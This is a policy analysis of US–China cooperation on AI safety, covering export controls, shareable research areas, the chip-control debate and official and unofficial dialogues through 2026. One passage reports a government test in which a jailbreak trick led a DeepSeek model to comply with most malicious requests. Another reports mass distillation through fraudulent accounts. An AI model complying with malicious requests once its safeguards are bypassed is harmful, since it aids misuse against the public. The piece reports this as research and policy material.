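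Universities also take precautions beyond the export rules. Harvard's *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025) says that staff may have to check foreign collaborators against government lists even when an activity is unfunded and involves no controlled exports. Events on Harvard's campus and free online events that anyone can watch generally need no such checks. A closed workshop abroad that Harvard helps to organise does need them, and the dialogues take this form. Harvard also warns that many joint research projects with listed universities "will be prohibited or restricted", whereas BIS emphasises that fundamental research remains open to those universities. A cautious professor who reads only Harvard's advice might well give up on joint research that BIS would allow.

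Both governments also limit who can travel. A 2020 US presidential proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington connects with China's military. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. Visa trouble had already kept some scientists away from the Pugwash conferences, as Guest and colleagues noted in their guide for organisers.

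Exchange continues despite these obstacles. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a Huawei employee, Xiao Yajun, among its contributors, along with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan sat on its steering committee. American companies were willing to have their employees listed with a Huawei employee seven years after IEEE stopped Huawei staff from reviewing papers. The result was a public document about research goals, the easiest kind of exchange to defend under the export rules.

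### Which safety research is easiest to share?

A scientist can obey every export rule and still help a rival, since the law lets anyone publish a method that makes AI more powerful. The most systematic attempt to sort out this problem is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered four risks. Joint work could make the most advanced AI more powerful everywhere, it could help the rival more than one's own side, it could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, and it could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then judged how serious each risk was in four areas of research:

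| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Greater gain for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

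Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because it mostly means checking claims already made. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used in a training run, for example, does not improve the resulting model. The two sides can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, aircraft carried only certified sensors with a set resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner who helps design a checking device could build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

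Protocols are written procedures and best practices, and they score lowest because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Two countries could agree on what counts as an "AI incident", so that their accident reports are comparable, without revealing how any model works. The Singapore meeting produced a larger example, a companion report on managing AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, and describes how rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union address each one. The main danger with protocols is political, since governments and companies have often used international standards to promote their own interests.

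Infrastructure is harder because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that two countries share for safety experiments could also train a more powerful model. Evaluations test what a model can do or is inclined to do. To find the worst it can do, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and their techniques can then be used to improve the model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, but it also greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers built the instruction into their products. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may also require secret knowledge about weapons or defences. Bucknall and colleagues did not think that countries should avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations, and they saw little risk in sharing work on less sensitive tests, such as those for bias.

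These ratings are the judgements of people who mostly favour cooperation. Siddiqui and another of the 22 authors worked at the Safe AI Forum, and Bengio was also an author. The group took up verification partly because the Venice dialogue had proposed it. They did not measure any of the risks, and they rated none worse than moderate. They also chose not to assess the benefits of cooperating in each area, so a government cannot tell from the ratings whether any of this work is worth the risk. Cooperation on an easy subject like protocols might also achieve little. Still, the paper makes specific claims that a sceptic can dispute, unlike general appeals for cooperation.

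### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

A sceptic might point out that none of the four areas in the table covers methods for training a model to behave well, the part of safety research most likely to make AI more powerful. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score well. Researchers worried about safety helped develop this method to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made the systems much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model it had trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips would value such a method very highly.

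Bucknall and colleagues accept that human-feedback training improves performance as well as safety. The objection that safety research helps a rival also applies beyond any single method. Companies and armies hesitate to rely on AI they cannot trust, so research can make a model more useful to them without making it more intelligent. Casper and Mindermann use this point to argue for safety research, describing worries about reliability and security as a major obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. They also maintain that sharing such research does little or no harm to the participants' competitive position. It is hard to see how both claims can be entirely true, because if worries about safety hold back the use of AI, an American who helps to solve the problem for everyone also helps Chinese companies to sell their products.

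In 2023, Guest and colleagues considered a version of this problem, which they called capabilities diffusion. They worried it could speed up progress before anyone was ready, put dangerous technology in more hands, and make employers reluctant to let their staff attend. But they thought the dialogues would add little to the diffusion already happening. A researcher who wants to share an idea can publish it, and one who thinks sharing it would be dangerous, or bad for business, will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. Participants from rival countries may be especially careful.

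American and British laboratories published the method of training models with human feedback, so Chinese researchers did not need a private meeting to learn about it. By 2023, researchers at Peking University had published a variant that trains a model separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chinese and American scientists also had much larger channels for exchanging research than the dialogues. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries wrote more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

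The argument is weaker where companies have stopped publishing. Guest and colleagues admitted that a participant might be willing to discuss unpublished work. An experienced engineer can also save a competitor months by mentioning what did not work, which papers often omit. The guide suggested banning technical specifics, keeping to conceptual questions, and perhaps leaving out people who work directly on the most advanced models. The organisers did not exclude the companies that build such models. The published statements contain no technical secrets, but outsiders cannot check what participants said in private.

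The guide's argument also applies to conversation, but joint research is different. Scientists who write code together for a year will exchange far more than they would over a weekend in Venice. Whether that helps a rival depends a good deal on how easily they can separate the safety idea from the rest of their technical work. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Scientists can likewise share a definition of an AI incident without revealing how their systems work, but this is usually not possible with a new training method.

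Some of the most urgent safety work is also among the hardest to share. The priorities that Casper and Mindermann list for 2026 include harder tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks and studies of how much a model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. They cite Bucknall and colleagues' paper to support cooperation on "risk evaluations", among other subjects. But Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as one of the more difficult areas and warn specifically about cyber and biological tests. The London dialogue chose the same two threats in April 2026. Washington and Beijing share an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI in these ways, but each would have to be careful about showing the other how it tests for the danger.

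## Can safety talks be kept separate from the dispute over chips?

Almost no one in the 2026 debate opposed AI safety talks between the United States and China. Participants disagreed about whether the United States should meanwhile tighten its chip controls, offer to loosen them, or keep them off the agenda. The question gained urgency in April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and again in May, when Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks.

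### The case for tightening the controls

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing will not accept real limits on its AI while it believes it can catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind and argues that stricter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Chinese leaders might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on their own models in return for limits on American ones, and that they would be afraid to cheat. Until then, he wants talks to cover only safety and expects little from them.

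McGuire pointed out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons at the time, which fits his argument. But the two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up. A country that is far behind may prefer to catch up rather than sign an agreement.

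Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months for a different reason. Its policy memo *2028* (2026), published on the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, argued that in a close race companies release models before testing them properly and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expected such a lead to bring more influence on safety in China. The memo also criticised Chinese developers' practices. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

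Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends. The argument could still be right, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also push one another to release models quickly, and a lead over China would not slow that race.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic damage. In a post quoted by Domino Theory, Triolo wrote that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made a similar point in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding doubted that a big American lead would make AI safer, and cited a mathematical model of AI races in which adding competitors sometimes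 reduces the danger. Ding also thought that tighter controls would undermine cooperation, especially if devices on chips proved to be a good way to verify agreements. Ding allowed that the controls might still be justified, but thought Anthropic should have acknowledged the harm to cooperation.

McGuire would say that there is little goodwill to lose. He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

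Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the American side of the talks, also attributed them to the American lead. He told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be "having the same discussions" if China were that far ahead. As Domino Theory noted, Bessent didn't say how much the chip controls had contributed to the lead. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the first official talks achieved very little, so its lead can't be the whole explanation. A former Biden official, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, thought that Mythos had also made the Trump administration take dangerous AI more seriously.

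### Would looser controls buy a safety agreement?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2023 but changed his mind in 2026. He explained why in an interview with The Wire China. During an eight-day book tour of China, he had about 30 conversations about AI and was surprised that people kept raising safety unprompted. He came to worry most about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful open-weight models, which the United States cannot prevent without China's help.

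Mallaby called the controls "an act of aggression". He would not give them up unilaterally, but thought loosening them in return for a safety agreement "would be a trade worth considering". Under the agreement he had in mind, each government would review new models before their release and block the release of powerful open-weight ones.

Mallaby admitted that his evidence was limited. His Chinese translator had warned that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told him that a treaty on AI would be harder to write than one on nuclear weapons, because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, while the same AI model can have harmless and dangerous uses. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, supported narrow talks about extreme risks but rejected any exchange of chips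 for safety. McGuire thought that China would probably break an agreement and that nobody could verify it. If China did break one, Washington could stop chip sales but couldn't take back the chips already sold.

Mallaby's proposal also depends on his claim that the controls have failed because they slow China only "a bit". He is mostly right about the models. He put Chinese laboratories six months behind, close to McGuire's estimate of eight, and in the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot shocked Silicon Valley when its Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. If the controls were meant to stop China from building powerful AI, they have failed.

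They have done much better at keeping China short of chips. McGuire estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic cited an analysis with the same figure for 2026 and 2% for 2027. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use power less efficiently.

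Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones partly because they don't rely only on Chinese chips. Anthropic said they also use smuggled chips and rented data centres in Southeast Asia. McGuire conceded on the podcast that a Chinese company could legally train a model on an American cloud service. American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means asking a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. So the controls have limited China's computing power much more than the quality of its models.

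This evidence weakens Mallaby's claim but may help his proposal. Because the controls do hurt China, Beijing has a reason to make concessions to have them lifted, though Washington would also lose more by lifting them than if they had little effect.

### Keeping chips off the agenda

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution paper by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), proposes discussing chips and safety in separate channels. Technical officials from the two governments would meet regularly to explain how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. Neither side would make concessions, and each would adopt whatever it found useful, for its own reasons. The safety talks would exclude export controls, China's open-weight models and Chinese access to the best American models, and Washington would not use the talks to hold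 back Chinese AI.

McGuire also wants export controls kept out of safety talks, so hawks and moderates in Washington agree on this point. But the arrangement suits the United States better than China, because the controls stay in place while Beijing sets aside its main complaint. It also excludes the limits on open-weight models that Mallaby considers essential.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggested that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting and stop describing every development in AI as part of a rivalry. Xiao did not ask Washington to lift its controls before talking. Experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and other unofficial talks were already discussing many of the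 technical issues, Xiao wrote, so the main obstacles were "less technical than political". Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which let the Americans decide much of what the talks would cover.

Official and semi-official statements were harsher. In late August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

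Two weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on its chip purchases. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing responded to the essay's call for containment, and its reaction supports Triolo's prediction, at least about tone. Yet that same week Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

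### What happened when the governments talked

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side (The Japan Times, 2024). The two governments published separate summaries and announced no agreement. The Americans raised China's "misuse of AI", while the Chinese complained about American "restrictions and pressure" (Associated Press, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*).

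McGuire says Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. Singer gives much the same account. But according to the White House statement (2024), the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator as well as the foreign ministry. The American team included the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, so the Chinese had some reason to bring the controls up. Ryan Hass, a former American official now at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

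Tarun Chhabra, one of the two leaders of the American team, ran the White House office where McGuire served as deputy. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra's testimony to the Senate, shows that he was Anthropic's head of national security by December 2025. McGuire's and Anthropic's accounts of China's attitude are therefore not entirely independent of each other.

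In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appeared in the published account of the meeting, not in a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that both governments already wanted this policy and negotiated only when and how to announce it. Xi also criticised American technology restrictions in Lima, but did not tie the nuclear statement to them. Sixteen days later the Commerce Department announced new export controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, and neither government withdrew the statement. McGuire doubts that the statement can serve as a model, because he cannot think of another military use of AI whose advantages both countries would give up.

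At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. Bessent said these would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from people and groups outside government. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May. Beijing listed the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington published no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Neither government announced any exchange of chips for safety. Around the same time, a US House committee advanced a bill to further restrict China's access to chipmaking tools, as a centre at Fudan University noted in its analysis of the summit.

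Accusations of theft then became as big a problem as chips. Just Security reported that Anthropic had said in February that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In the summer Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. In August CTV News reported Triolo's warning that punishing them could provoke enough retaliation to wreck both the talks and the next summit. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless".

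The talks went ahead 12 days later. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and announced that the AI dialogue was now in place. Bessent had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Triolo's warning has not been fully tested, because an accusation is milder than sanctions.

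These talks were hardly separate from the trade dispute. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and CTV News had reported in August that export controls increasingly dominated the trade talks. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later but reached no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

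In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would have been the kind of agreement McGuire thought unlikely, but no written statement after the meeting included it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons still seems to be the most specific limit on AI that the two governments have put in writing.

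### Can unofficial talks do better?

One series of unofficial talks covers the military questions that the International Dialogues on AI Safety avoid. Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have discussed AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). China Daily reported that they held 11 rounds in the first five years and published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024. The talks have continued under three American administrations and through every round of chip controls.

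R. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part for seven years, discussed the series with Hass in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the talks relied on mutual interest because there was no mutual trust. Asked about doubts that outsiders can achieve anything, he said officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question. Unofficial experts can do that work, and governments can deny any connection with ideas they dislike. Hass added that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and that progress came in jumps. Both men take part in the talks, so they have reason to praise them. A glossary is also a modest result for five years. But staying out of the official dispute has let the experts keep meeting.

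In the 1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with colleagues from Chinese weapons laboratories on ways to verify arms agreements and guard nuclear material from theft. In 1998 they demonstrated some of the equipment together in Beijing. Then American investigators began to suspect that China had stolen warhead designs. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox published that accusation in May 1999. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 offences, but dropped 58 of them in return for his guilty plea to one count of mishandling defence information.

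Relations were also strained because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade earlier that month. Washington called the bombing an accident, and Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. The laboratories had chosen a subject that served both countries, but a quarrel about other secrets helped to end their work. Accusations of distillation could also help to end joint research on AI safety. The dialogues are less exposed to such disputes because most of their participants are not government employees and their main product is a public statement.

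Supporters of strict chip controls can take part in safety talks. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which favours tighter controls, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements as an individual, though the signatures do not show Bowman's personal view on chips. Hawks can also value talks as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that official talks would help Washington to understand China's weaknesses in AI and perhaps exploit them. That may reassure Americans who think dialogue is naive, but it would also give Chinese scientists a good reason to say less.

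McGuire criticizes official talks, and his article does not mention the International Dialogues on AI Safety. His main charge is that Beijing uses safety talks to seek access to American technology. That would be hard to prove from the dialogues' statements, which contain no request that the United States sell chips to China.
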